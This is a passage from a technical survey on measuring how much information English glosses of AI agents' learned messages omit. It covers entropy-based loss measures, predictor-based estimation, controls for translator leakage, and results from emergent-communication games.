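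If yes and no are equally likely, a person who guesses from either version is right 75 percent of the time, so a test of guessing accuracy would find no loss. But suppose a correct guess earns 1, a wrong guess loses 2, and the person may decline to guess and earn 0. With the original signal, the best policy is to decline when the neutral form appears, which earns 0.6 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.40 on average. With the garbled version, the person can't tell which cases were neutral, so the best policy is to always guess, which earns 0.75 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.25.

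The message ranks above its gloss, but two glosses of it can't always be ranked against each other. A gloss that gives only the place and one that gives only the urgency are both garblings of the same message, but neither can be produced from the other, so which is better depends on the decision. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) describes Blackwell's ordering as quite demanding, leaving many sources unranked.

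Counting bits does not settle such cases reliably. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) constructs two signals about a state with three values. Two of the values call for different actions, and a correct action earns 1. At the third value, the action makes no difference. The first signal leaves an average of 1.25 bits of uncertainty about the state, and the second leaves 0.91. Yet the best use of the first signal earns 0.5 on average, while the best use of the second earns 0.375. The second signal's advantage in bits comes largely from identifying the third value. If two glosses of a message had these properties, the one with the higher completeness would be worse for this decision.

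### A distinction that appears in one message out of a hundred

If only 1 percent of trips to each place are urgent, instead of half, the uncertainty about urgency falls from 1 bit to 0.08 bits. The message then carries 2.08 bits, of which "Go north" still keeps 2, so the omission loss is 0.08 bits. Completeness rises from 67 to 96 percent, even though the gloss is unchanged and still leaves out urgency.

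A reader who knows that 1 percent of trips are urgent will assume that each trip is ordinary. This reader is right about 99 percent of the messages and wrong about every urgent one. The divergence for a single message shows the difference:

| Kind of message | Share of messages | Divergence (nats) | Divergence (bits) | Contribution to the average (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
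| Urgent | 1% | 4.6 | 6.64 | 0.066 |

Urgent messages account for 82 percent of the loss, but the total is so small that the average alone gives no reason to look for them. The average also makes a reader's mistaken beliefs look harmless. If the reader thinks only one trip in a thousand is urgent, a tenth of the true rate, the misstatement loss is just 0.02 bits.

At the average distance of 0.056 nats, Proposition 1 limits the fall in reward to 0.33. The actual fall is 0.01 if each trip counts equally, since the reader fails on one trip in a hundred. For the urgent messages alone, D is 4.6 and the proposition again guarantees nothing, which is correct because the reader gets all of them wrong.

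### Reporting more than an average

Privacy researchers measure how much an output reveals about a secret, which is the reverse of measuring how much a rendering hides. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) points out that mutual information suits a channel that people use many times, but not an adversary who sees a single output. Likewise, an average suits a reader of glosses who wants to know how much a long stream of routine messages conveys in total, but it is a poor guide for one who has to act on the next message.

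**Per-message reports** give the loss for each message or each kind of message. *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2022) shows what this adds by comparing two channels that disclose something about a secret with three equally likely values. Both have the same overall leakage by a standard measure, but in one channel every output reveals the same amount, while in the other, one output in six reveals the secret completely. *Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy* (2026) warns that averages can severely underestimate the risk from such rare outputs.

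The most important per-message figures rest on the least data. When 1 percent of messages are urgent, a sample of 100 has a 37 percent chance of containing none, and a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one requires about 300 messages. Summarising the figures can also hide the rare losses again. Saeidian and colleagues consider guarantees that hold for all but a small share of outputs. For the glosses here, someone could truthfully report that 99 percent of messages lose no more than 0.014 bits, even though the exceptions would be exactly the urgent ones.

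**Worst-case reports** give the largest loss on any single message. Here it is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, because the message makes urgency certain while the gloss leaves it at 1 percent. Saeidian and colleagues use the same kind of ratio, but with a person's belief before an observation in place of the gloss. They prove that the largest such ratio is the most the observation can multiply the person's expected gain, for any gains that are never negative. For example, on a bet that pays 1 only if the trip is urgent, the reader of "Go north" expects 0.01 and someone who understands the message expects 1. The worst case therefore covers every such decision without anyone having to list them.

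This measure is also a strict standard. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) proves that requiring a small value on its privacy version is stricter than requiring small mutual information. If a signal gives the right answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question 60 percent of the time, its mutual information is 0.03 bits, but the privacy version gives 0.26 bits. The same paper objects that the gain function that produces the maximum may have no practical interpretation, so the figure could describe a decision that nobody faces. The maximum also does not reflect how often information is lost, so a gloss that omits urgency only for trips north has the same worst case as one that always omits it.

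**Stake-weighted reports** express the loss in terms of its consequences. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the value of a signal, for a given decision problem, as the difference between what a perfectly rational agent would earn with the signal and without it. A gloss can be scored by how much less such an agent earns with it than with the message. Suppose that failing to hurry on an urgent trip costs 100, hurrying on an ordinary trip wastes 2, and the message also names one of two equally good doors. The three kinds of report then rank the glosses differently:

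| What the gloss omits | Average loss (bits) | Worst-case loss (bits) | Average cost per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency, on every trip | 0.08 | 6.64 | 1.00 |
| Urgency, on trips north only | 0.02 | 6.64 | 0.25 |
| The door | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

By the average in bits, leaving out the door is by far the worst choice, although it has no consequences.

The decision loss from an omission depends on how well the reader responds to it. If missing an urgent trip carries a loss of 500, a reader who never hurries loses an average of 5 per trip, and one who always hurries loses 1.98. A rational reader would always hurry, so the omission causes a loss of 1.98, but a reader who doesn't know that urgent trips exist would still lose 5. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) includes the same caveat about values calculated for an ideal user, since people may misinterpret a signal or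 give it too much or too little weight. A stake-weighted report is more useful if it gives the loss for actual readers as well as for rational ones.

The larger difficulty is that someone has to know the payoffs. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) proposes an analysis for tasks with ambiguous or unknown payoffs, which ranks sources across a family of scoring rules. This avoids choosing one set of payoffs, but a ranking that must hold under every rule in the family will leave some pairs of glosses unranked, as Blackwell's does. The problem is harder for people who supervise unfamiliar agents, because they cannot judge the importance of a distinction they haven't noticed.

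A supervisor can partly avoid this problem when messages are made of discrete symbols. H(M|G) is the average of −log₂ p(m|g), a score that anyone can compute for a single message without a list of states or payoffs. The message about an urgent trip north scores 6.64 bits, even if nobody has thought of urgency. Rare synonyms also score highly, but the supervisor can use the scores to choose a short list of messages to examine, first checking whether the listener acts differently when it receives them.

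## Estimating the loss with trained listeners

The losses so far were calculated for a code with known probabilities. For real agents, researchers have only a record of what the agents saw, sent and did, and have to estimate the probabilities from it. One method, listener prediction, is to train one model to predict the speaker's state from the message and another to predict it from the gloss, and compare their errors.

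### The procedure

1. Record many exchanges. For each one, keep the state X, the message M, the listener's context C and its action A, and have the translator write a gloss G. Fix the list of distinctions that make up X before looking at the results.
2. Hold back part of the record for testing. Hold back whole conversations, because a predictor might recognise a conversation it has partly seen.
3. Train one predictor on the context alone, a second on the context and the gloss, and a third on the context and the message. Each assigns a probability to every possible state.
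4. Compute each predictor's average log loss on the held-back exchanges, in bits. Call the results L₀, L_G and L_M. The difference L_G − L_M is a first estimate of the omission loss.
5. Train a fourth predictor on the context, the gloss and the message together, with loss L_GM. The difference L_G − L_GM is a second estimate, which shows what the message still adds for someone who has the gloss.
6. Show the glosses to a reader who takes them at face value, and ask for probabilities. That reader's log loss minus L_G estimates the misstatement loss.

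With four places, two levels of urgency, no useful context and ideal predictors, L₀ is 3 bits. The translation "Go north" omits the urgency, so L_G is 1 bit, while L_M and L_GM are both 0. Both estimates of the omission loss are then 1 bit. Step 6 needs a separate reader because a trained predictor learns the translator's habits, such as always swapping two words, and corrects for them.

Repeating steps 3 to 5 with the action A in place of X measures how well the gloss predicts the listener's behaviour. If the listener never hurries, "Go north" predicts its action as well as the message does, even though the gloss omits the message's urgency. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2027) estimate how well a latent message predicts whether the speaker's own answer is correct, and separately use interventions to test whether the listener relies on the message.

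### Why the simple difference can mislead

Like any reader, a predictor pays for its own false beliefs as well as for what its source leaves out, so apart from sampling noise its loss is an upper bound on the conditional entropy. Writing e_G and e_M for the two predictors' divergences from the truth gives

L_G − L_M = omission loss + e_G − e_M

The two predictors rarely have equal skill. The one that reads glosses can start from a language model already trained on English, while the one that reads messages has to learn an unfamiliar code from the recorded exchanges. If e_G is 0 and e_M is 1 bit, the estimated loss for "Go north" falls from 1 bit to 0. If e_M is 1.4 bits, the estimate is −0.4 bits, and the gloss appears to contain more information than the message it translates.

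McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, point out that a difference between two such losses is neither an upper nor a lower bound on mutual information. Using pairs of English and German sentences, they trained one model to predict a sentence by itself and another to predict it from its translation. The gap between the models' losses gave an estimate of 54.72 bits of shared information per pair. When they shuffled the pairs, so that each sentence was matched with an unrelated one, the estimate was −2.64 bits. An error of that size is small next to 54.72 bits but larger than an omission loss of 1 bit.

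If the experimenter designed the game so that the eight states are equally likely, H(X) is exactly 3 bits, and 3 − L_M is a lower bound on I(X;M), up to sampling noise. Similarly, if the translator uses only a handful of phrases, the experimenter can estimate H(X|G) almost exactly from plentiful data, and H(X|G) − L_GM is then a lower bound on the omission loss. A positive bound is good evidence that the gloss omits something, because the predictor given the message did better than any reader of the gloss alone could.

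Showing that an omission is small is much harder than showing that it is large, because it requires a guarantee that no better predictor could extract more information from the message. McAllester and Stratos compare such guarantees to proofs that superintelligence does not exist.

### Information that a given reader can use

Limited skill does not have to count as an error. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make it part of the definition. They first choose a predictive family V, which is the set of predictors a reader may use, such as all linear classifiers. The conditional V-entropy H_V(X|M) is the lowest average log loss that any member of the family can achieve from M, and H_V(X) is the lowest without any input. The usable information is

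I_V(M → X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X|M)

The family V must allow a predictor to ignore its input, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains linear predictors with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, usable information equals the fraction of variance explained multiplied by the total variance. The fraction of variance explained is also used to score natural language autoencoders, which rebuild a model's internal state from a description of it.

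Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with encryption. An encrypted text and its plain version have the same mutual information with the topic, because unlimited computation could decrypt the text. But a reader who cannot decrypt it learns almost nothing about the topic from it. Decryption therefore increases usable information but not mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that this doesn't contradict the rule that processing cannot add information, because the processing only makes existing information easier to use.

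Translating a message is similar to decrypting it, so a gloss can contain more usable information than its message, and a negative L_G − L_M may be correct for the chosen predictors. A supervisor can then conclude that the gloss is the better source for readers of that ability, but cannot tell whether the translator left anything out. Predictors used to find out what the gloss omits from what the listener received should read the code at least as well as the listener does. One sensible choice is to reuse the listener's own network and train only a final layer that outputs probabilities.

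The choice of family also affects how much data one needs. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, an estimate from N examples is off by at most 4R + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/N), where R measures how easily the family fits random noise and B is the largest absolute value of any log probability. A simpler family has a smaller R and is less likely to overfit, but it may miss information that the listener uses.

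### What the message adds to the gloss

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) addresses a problem that the simple difference still has under usable information, in the setting of language models' internal states. Researchers often test whether such a state encodes a property, such as a word's part of speech, by training a small classifier on it and comparing the result with a baseline. Suppose a state encodes the part of speech only for words whose part of speech the baseline can't determine. Such words are uncommon, so the state scores below the baseline even though it contains the information the baseline lacks.

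The same thing can happen with a message and its gloss. Suppose a linear predictor can decode the urgency from the message but not the place. L_M is then 2 bits, and with L_G at 1 bit, the simple difference L_G − L_M is −1 bit. Given both the gloss and the message, the predictor can get the place from the gloss and the urgency from the message, so L_GM is 0. The second estimate, L_G − L_GM, is 1 bit, which is the true omission loss.

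Hewitt and colleagues call this conditional probing. They train one predictor on the baseline joined to the representation, and another on the baseline joined to a row of zeros, so both have the same form. For a gloss, the baseline is G and the representation is M.

They applied the method to ELMo, a language model with two layers above its basic word vectors. By the simple difference, the first layer had 0.20 bits more information about part of speech than the word vectors did, and the second layer had 0.16 bits more. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the apparent decline between layers. In RoBERTa, a deeper model, the simple difference suggested that later layers lost part-of-speech information. Conditioning showed that most of the lost information was already in the word vectors. Conditioning did not change the results for named entities or sentiment.

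Conditional probing can still underestimate or overestimate the omission. If the predictors cannot extract urgency from the message, then L_GM equals L_G and the estimated omission is zero, even if the gloss leaves urgency out. If they can extract urgency from the message but cannot use the word "urgent" in the gloss, the estimate counts urgency as omitted even though the gloss states it. Repeating the estimate with stronger predictors helps, as does testing the whole procedure on glosses from which someone has deliberately removed a known distinction. If the procedure misses a planted omission, an estimate of zero on other glosses is weak evidence that they omit nothing.

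The same predictors also score each message. The score is log₂ of the probability assigned to the true state with the message, minus log₂ of the probability assigned without it. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the single-example version of usable information can be negative, meaning the predictor would have done better to ignore the input. High scores point to rare omissions that an average hides, such as urgency when only one trip in a hundred is urgent. A predictor can find these omissions only if it saw enough urgent trips in training.

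### Counting discrete messages

When messages are short strings of symbols, counting how often each string occurs with each state avoids the need to train a listener, but with few examples it overestimates the information in the messages. Suppose the speaker picks one of a million strings at random, regardless of the state. In a record of 100 exchanges, nearly every string occurs once, and so with just one state. The estimate from these counts is then no remaining uncertainty about the state and almost 3 bits of mutual information, although the true mutual information is zero.

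Using fewer distinct messages reduces the bias but does not eliminate it. For two unrelated variables with r and c possible values, a standard approximation for the average information counted after N samples is (r − 1)(c − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits. With 8 states and 16 messages, this is 0.15 bits after 500 exchanges and 0.015 bits after 5,000.

The omission loss compares two quantities estimated from counts, and their biases may differ. If a speaker has 200 messages and a translator has ten phrases, the omission loss will look too large, because counting inflates the message's information more than the gloss's. With free-form English, nearly every gloss may be a unique sentence. The counts then suggest that each gloss identifies its state, and the omission loss looks like zero whatever the sentences mean. Held-out log loss avoids this problem because a predictor built from counts can't use a string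 it hasn't seen, so its loss on new glosses is high.

Different implementations of the same counting score can also disagree about a language. Residual entropy measures how neatly the parts of a message correspond to attributes such as colour and shape. It divides the message's positions into groups, one per attribute, measures the uncertainty about each attribute given the symbols in its group, and takes the division with the lowest average uncertainty. At a score of 0, a translator could translate one group of symbols as the colour and another as the shape without losing anything.

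Perkins (2021), in *Neural Networks Can Understand Compositional Functions That Humans Do Not*, compared three implementations on artificial languages. Each object had two attributes with five possible values each, and each message was ten symbols long, with two possible symbols at each position. The first implementation tried every way of dividing the message positions between the attributes. The second, adapted from earlier published code, used a greedy search. The third, which Perkins introduced for speed, assigned each position to the attribute with which it shared the most information. The table gives the unnormalised scores.

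| Artificial language | Every division | Greedy search | Perkins's faster version |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word per attribute, in fixed order | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The same, with positions rearranged | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Word order depends on one attribute | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Each symbol added to the one before | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Messages scrambled by a fixed projection | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
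| A random message for each object | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

Under the first implementation, even a language of random messages divides perfectly into a part for each attribute. Perkins suggests that long messages can be divided in so many ways that at least one division probably gives zero by luck. Luck alone doesn't seem enough to explain the result for the random language. Ten positions can be divided between two attributes in about a thousand ways. If each attribute gets five two-valued symbols, those five can form 32 patterns, and the chance that random patterns for 25 objects never confuse two values of the attribute is roughly one in ten thousand. The other five symbols would have to pass the same test for the second attribute. A difference in the code or the data may therefore be part of the explanation.

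A second comparison used three attributes, four possible symbols and shorter messages. The exhaustive search gave the random language a normalised score of 0.50, and the faster version gave it 0.62. For the language that adds each symbol to the one before, the scores were 0.08 and 0.39. A residual entropy is therefore hard to interpret unless whoever reports it names the implementation and gives that implementation's score on a random language of the same size.

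### Limits on measuring large amounts of information

Counting fails for vectors, which almost never repeat, so researchers have developed neural networks that estimate mutual information directly. McAllester and Stratos prove that, without assumptions about the data, any high-confidence lower bound on mutual information computed from N samples will almost never exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats, or 47 bits for a million samples. The same experiments with translated sentences also included pairs of related news articles, which shared an estimated 120 bits. Certifying that figure with such a bound would take about 10¹⁷ pairs.

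The reason is similar to the birthday problem. If N samples contain no repeats, we can't tell whether the source has an unlimited number of values or only a few multiples of N². In the second case, its entropy is only about 2 ln N. The limit matters if X is a whole passage of text, but not if X is place and urgency, since no message can carry more than 3 bits about them. This is one more reason to define X as a short list of distinctions.

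The limit applies to guarantees, and an estimate without one can still be accurate. In a synthetic test with a true value of 106.3 nats, McAllester and Stratos got 104.2 from the difference between two log losses, using a predictor of the correct form. Five established estimators gave between 4.85 and 62 nats, and a hybrid of two of them gave 10.5. The lowest figure came from CPC, whose estimates cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of examples it compares at once. With 128 examples, the maximum is 7 bits, or 4.85 nats. If a message had 20 bits about the state and its gloss had 12, CPC could give about 7 bits for both, and the omission would not be detected.

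Other estimators have no such ceiling but are unstable. Song and Ermon (2019) prove in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* that, for two common estimators, the variance of the estimate grows exponentially with the true information, even after ideal training. For a message with b bits, the variance is at least about (2ᵇ − 1)/n with n samples. Keeping it at 0.01 takes at least 700 samples for 3 bits and about 100 million for 20 bits.

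Song and Ermon also propose three tests that any estimator should pass. The estimate should be zero for independent variables, should never rise when the data are processed, and should double for two independent copies of the data. None of the estimators they examined passed all three on images. The second test matters most for glosses, because an estimator that fails it can assign a gloss more information than its message.

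Later work has improved the estimators, but the problem remains. *MIST* (2025) trained a network to output mutual information directly, and the network roughly passed the independence test but not the other two. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) reports reliable estimates from as few as 256 samples of 500-dimensional data if the dependence has a simple low-dimensional structure. Its method also flags unreliable estimates. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) found that no method was best everywhere and that many neural estimators did better when the data was compressed first.

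For a short list of distinctions, held-out log loss is simpler, and its sampling error is easy to bound. If a predictor never gives any state a probability below 1/1,024, its loss never exceeds 10 bits. Under a bound that McAllester and Stratos use, 10,000 held-out messages are then enough to estimate its average loss to within 0.14 bits with 95 percent confidence. If only 1 percent of trips are urgent, the omission loss of "Go north" is 0.08 bits, and measuring each loss to within that amount takes about 29,000 messages. The bound is conservative, so the real error will often be smaller.

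### When the translator knows more than the message

These estimates assume that all the information in the gloss comes from the message. Translator leakage occurs when a gloss predicts the state because of something else the translator knew. Suppose the speaker's state also includes whether the road is wet, with even odds, which raises the total to 4 bits. The message gives the place and the urgency. The translator has read the earlier conversation, which mentioned the road, and writes "Go north, the road is wet". The gloss and the message each give 3 of the 4 bits, so L_G − L_M is zero even though the gloss omitted the urgency and added the road's condition.

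The fourth predictor can separate the two because it sees both the message and the gloss, which together contain all the information. The message adds 1 bit to the gloss, which is the omission, and the gloss adds 1 bit to the message, which is the leak. For ideal predictors, a gloss made from the message alone adds nothing to the message, so a positive L_M − L_GM suggests a leak, but doesn't prove one, because a weak predictor may extract information more easily from English. Giving every predictor the earlier conversation also removes the credit for the wet road, but only if the predictors see everything the translator saw.

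A translator's background knowledge doesn't add information in the strict sense, but it can distort the estimates. A translator may guess a person's country from a name in the message, while a predictor trained on a few thousand messages may not know where that name is common. The gloss then scores higher than the message, and it includes the translator's guess as if it were part of the message.

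Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested how much translators rely on such knowledge. They studied two methods that put one language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, into a second model that answers questions about them in English. One method, Patchscopes, inserts a single token's activation and needs no training. The other, LIT, trains the second model on activations from every token. The questions were about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport.

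As a control, Li and colleagues gave the second model only the original text and the question, without the activations. With Llama 3.1 8B in both roles, the text-only model averaged 0.64 accuracy over six kinds of question, the same as LIT, and Patchscopes averaged 0.38. With Ministral 8B, the text-only model averaged 0.68, LIT 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27. LIT did better than the text-only model on a few kinds of question, such as those about athletes' sports with Llama. But high accuracy on this benchmark is not evidence that a translator read the activations.

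Another experiment trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the activations, then answered the questions from the reconstruction. This matched or beat LIT on four of the six kinds of question. The result is discouraging for anyone who wants to know what the first model added to its input, because a good description may only restate that input. It is less discouraging for measuring a latent message, because if the state is the text that the speaker read, a complete gloss should recover that text from the activations. Leakage occurs only if the translator gets the text, or the answer, from elsewhere.

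To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people with a home country, a favourite food and other attributes, and trained the first model on their biographies. When the attributes matched stereotypes about the names, LIT named the right country 72 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for the text-only model. When they shuffled the attributes among the people, the figures fell to 3 and 2 percent. When both names and attributes were made up, every method scored zero on every attribute, although the first model had learned the facts.

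They then reversed the arrangement, so that the second model knew the invented facts and the first did not. A faithful translation would have contained none of these facts, but LIT still answered 12 to 45 percent of the questions correctly, and Patchscopes 24 to 50 percent. Averaged over the six attributes, LIT scored 0.27 in this test, compared with 0.24 in a similar test where both models had learned the facts. Some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but none can have come from the first model's knowledge. The tests used fairly small models and mostly question answering, so the size of the effect may differ for larger models or other kinds of gloss.

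### Controls for leakage

Four controls apply these lessons to glosses of agents' messages:

| Control | What changes | Result if the gloss comes from the message |
|---|---|---|
| No message | The translator gets the context and instructions but no message | The gloss predicts the state no better than the context does |
| Mismatched message | The translator gets a message from another exchange | The gloss describes the other exchange's state |
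| Shuffled states | The analyst pairs each gloss with the wrong state before training the predictors | The estimated information is close to zero |
| Invented facts | The message contains facts that the translator could not know | The gloss still reports them |

The first two controls test the translator, and the mismatched message is usually the stronger one. A translator with no message may refuse to answer or write something vague, which makes the real glosses look better. A message from another exchange is well formed and gives no sign that anything is wrong, provided the exchange is similar. Otherwise, the translator may notice that the message doesn't fit the conversation.

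Pairing the glosses with shuffled states tests the estimator. If the predictors measure 0.3 bits in these mismatched pairs, a result of 0.3 bits with the correct pairs is no evidence that the glosses carry information about the states. Zhang and Emu use the same kind of reference when they estimate what a latent message encodes. Shuffling can't detect a leak from the conversation, because it breaks the connection between gloss and state whether that connection came through the message or the conversation.

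Invented facts can reveal a translator that guesses, but when a translator fails to report one, the message may not contain the fact or the translator may be unable to read it. A predictor trained directly on the messages can help tell which. If the predictor recovers the fact and the gloss doesn't, the translator failed to read it. Li and colleagues ran such a check after training the second model on the invented facts, using a linear classifier on the first model's activations. The classifier did about as well as LIT, with accuracies between 18 and 38 percent, so that test gave little sign that the translator missed information the classifier could read.

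## Translation experiments in small communication games

In a small communication game, the experimenters generate the speaker's state, so they know what each message was about and can check a translation against it. Andreas and colleagues did this in 2017 to test their translator, which picks the phrase that would give a listener the belief closest to the one the message produces.

### Colours, birds and two cars

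Andreas and colleagues used three games. The agents were neural networks that exchanged vectors of 64 numbers. Two of the games were reference games with two candidates that both agents could see, colours in one and photographs of birds in the other. For these, they took human wording from existing collections of colour names and bird descriptions. The third was a driving game in which each car had a random starting point and a random goal. Pairs of paid online workers played close to 400 driving games and exchanged more than 2,000 messages, and the researchers set aside 100 games for testing.

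In the main test, a reader saw a translated message and two possible speaker states, and guessed which state the speaker was in. The reader was a program, fitted to the human data, that scored how well a sentence matched a state based on the sentence's words, ignoring their order. It gave the same answer as people 83 percent of the time for colours and 77 percent for both birds and driving. The table gives the share of correct guesses reported by Andreas and colleagues.

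| Speaker's message and who reads it | Colours | Birds | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's vector, read by the agents' own listener | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Person's English, read by the program | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Agent's vector, translated by belief, read by the program | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Agent's vector, translated by frequency, read by the program | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Random phrase, read by the program | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

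The frequency method, the conventional baseline, picks whatever people most often say in the same situations. In the driving game it did worse than a coin toss, and the belief method did only slightly better than one.

These accuracies put a lower bound on the information lost. If two states are equally likely and a listener picks the right one with probability a, the message carries at least 1 − h(a) bits about the state, where h(a) is the entropy of an event with probability a. For the agents' own listener in the driving game, this is 0.39 bits. Conversely, if an ideal reader is right with probability a, the message carries at most 2a − 1 bits, which is 0.14 bits for the translations. So if the program made the best possible use of the translations, they omitted at least 0.25 of the bit needed to tell the two states apart. The same calculation gives at least 0.21 bits for birds and about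 0.28 for colours.

The program was simple, so some of that gap may be due to the program and not the translation. But it guessed correctly 77 percent of the time from messages that people wrote while driving, so its weakness is unlikely to explain most of the fall to 57 percent. The translator may have chosen poorly among the phrases, or no player may have typed a phrase for what the agents were sending. These accuracies can't distinguish between those two explanations.

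### Why a translation can beat a person's own words

In the colour game, the agent's vectors scored 1.00 and their translations scored 0.86. The translation lost information, as expected, because a gloss can't contain more information than the message it translates. Human descriptions scored only 0.83, but this doesn't break the rule because they were different messages, not the source of the translations.

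Suppose the two colours are magenta and a dull pink, and the target is magenta. A person might say "pink", which fits both. An agent trained only to separate the two colours sends a vector that does so, and the translator may render it as "magenta". The translation is more useful than the person's word because it started from a better message. Andreas and colleagues explain the result by suggesting that the agent had found a more effective strategy than the people in the data.

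The reader program may also have contributed. The translator estimated what phrases mean from the same kind of human data that the researchers used to fit the reader, so it may favour phrases that work better for the program than for a person. A difference of 3 points is small when the reader disagrees with people on 17 percent of colour judgements.

The disagreement matters more in the driving game. If the program and people differ on 23 percent of translated messages, people's accuracy could be up to 23 points above or below the program's 57 percent. The comparison between translators is probably more reliable than the 57 percent figure, since the same reader judged them all.

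Andreas and colleagues also tested whether agents could drive with a human partner. They replayed a recorded human player's moves and translated that player's messages into vectors for the agent driving the other car. Games succeeded 67 percent of the time with either belief-based or frequency-based translation, 64 percent with random translation, and 71 percent when two agents shared their own code. Success rate therefore barely distinguished the two methods from random translation. Average reward separated them somewhat better, at 1.54 for belief, 1.49 for frequency, 1.35 for random and 1.93 for the agents' own code.

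### The candidates decide which omissions a test can detect

A reader who chooses between two states needs only enough information to tell those two apart. In the example with four places and two levels of urgency, a reader of "Go north" might choose between the true state and one of the other seven, picked at random. The two differ only in urgency one time in seven, and then the reader has to guess. Otherwise, the reader can identify the true state from the place. The reader is therefore right 13 times out of 14, or 93 percent of the time, although the gloss omits one of the message's three bits.

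The same reader is right 50 percent of the time if the wrong candidate always differs from the true state only in urgency, or if all eight states are candidates. So a test can reveal an omitted distinction only if some candidates differ from the true state in that distinction and little else.

The choice of distractors, the wrong candidates in a reference game, also affects what agents learn to encode during training. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that uniformly chosen distractors lead to coarse messages, while distractors that differ from the target in one detail force the speaker to encode that detail. An experimenter can test whether a gloss omits a particular detail by choosing distractors in the same way. But the experimenter has to suspect the omission first, and any list of distinctions has the same limitation.

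### Measuring each attribute separately

Agents can score well in a communication game even when their messages leave out information about the objects. Ohmer and colleagues tested this with 64 kinds of object that differ in colour, size and shape. Their standard agents, whose vision the researchers had not adjusted, chose the right object from three in 95.9 percent of test rounds. But effectiveness, the share of an attribute's entropy that the messages resolve, averaged only 0.676 over the three attributes, and the messages relied heavily on colour.

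Those two figures are compatible. A code that gave colour and size perfectly and nothing about shape would have an average effectiveness of 0.667. The listener would still win about 95.3 percent of rounds, because each of the two distractors matches the target in both colour and size only 3 times in 63. The real codes were less tidy, but in this game a listener using a gloss that never mentioned shape would have won almost as often as one using the full code.

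When Ohmer and colleagues trained the agents' vision to emphasise all three attributes, average effectiveness rose to 0.738 and the share of rounds won rose by less than one percentage point, to 96.8 percent. Using more distractors and a larger vocabulary encouraged the agents to send more information about every attribute. The messages predicted the listener's choice about as well as they predicted the target, so in these games the per-attribute scores describe both the information the speaker put into a message and the information the listener got from it.

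*Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026) made a similar inventory for a task in which messages help steer a vehicle towards a goal. It compared messages from 25 training runs with a list of candidate meanings, using a score called lift, where zero means no association. The direction of the goal, given as a sector, scored 0.176 and the required steering angle 0.167. Distance scored 0.021 and elapsed time 0.011. Whether the vehicle was already pointing the right way had no measurable lift. A translator with words only for sectors would therefore miss part of what the messages convey about steering. It is hard to tell how much, because the goal's sector and the steering angle probably overlap, and lift is calculated for each meaning separately.

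An inventory of this kind applies to one pair of agents and would be useless for another, even with the same task and training. *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* also paired speakers and listeners from different training runs, in all 600 possible combinations. Each run had produced an excellent code, but agents from different runs could not understand each other, and no relabelling of the symbols came close to fixing this.

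*The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026) trained a classifier to identify the speaker's situation from invented symbols. It was right 58 percent of the time, where chance was 25 percent. With a code that the researchers had designed, it was right every time, yet agents using that code were about 50 percent less efficient on the paper's measure. The classifier may have been too weak to decode the invented symbols, or the symbols may have divided situations differently from the researchers' categories. If so, no gloss written in those categories would be complete. The agents' greater efficiency with the invented code makes this second explanation plausible but doesn't establish it.

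More automated methods still start from a list of meanings. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* matches pieces of messages with pieces of meaning, given the complete meaning of every message in advance. Its method can find that a certain pair of symbols stands for "red", but only if somebody has recorded which objects were red.

### Codes for properties that have no name

Agents can also succeed by communicating properties that nobody would think to list. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) repeated an earlier reference game with photographs of 463 concepts, such as beavers and bayonets. The speaker saw two photographs of different concepts and sent one of 100 symbols, and the listener had to pick the target. In one version, both agents saw the same photographs, and in the other, they saw different photographs of the same two concepts, which should have encouraged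 them to use symbols for the concepts themselves.

Bouchacourt and Baroni first computed how similar every pair of photographs was in each agent's internal representations. In the version with shared photographs, the two agents' similarities correlated at 0.98 with each other but at only 0.33 with those in the input features, which came from a network trained to recognise objects. For example, two avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input but −0.27 in the speaker's representations, while a cabin in a field and a telephone went from 0.02 to 0.94.

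Then they replaced the photographs with random noise, which contains no objects. The table gives the percentage of rounds won, where chance is 50%.

| Agents trained on | Same photographs | Different photographs | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100 | 72 | 95 |
| Different photographs | 98 | 83 | 87 |

The agents communicated about noise almost as well as about photographs, so their code doesn't need concepts to work. It probably relies on low-level properties of the input that English has no convenient words for. Translating the messages into object names could therefore hide the same kind of gap in meaning as translating Mu and Goodman's messages with a dictionary of colours and shapes. A translator fitted to photographs would presumably still name objects when the agents are looking at noise.

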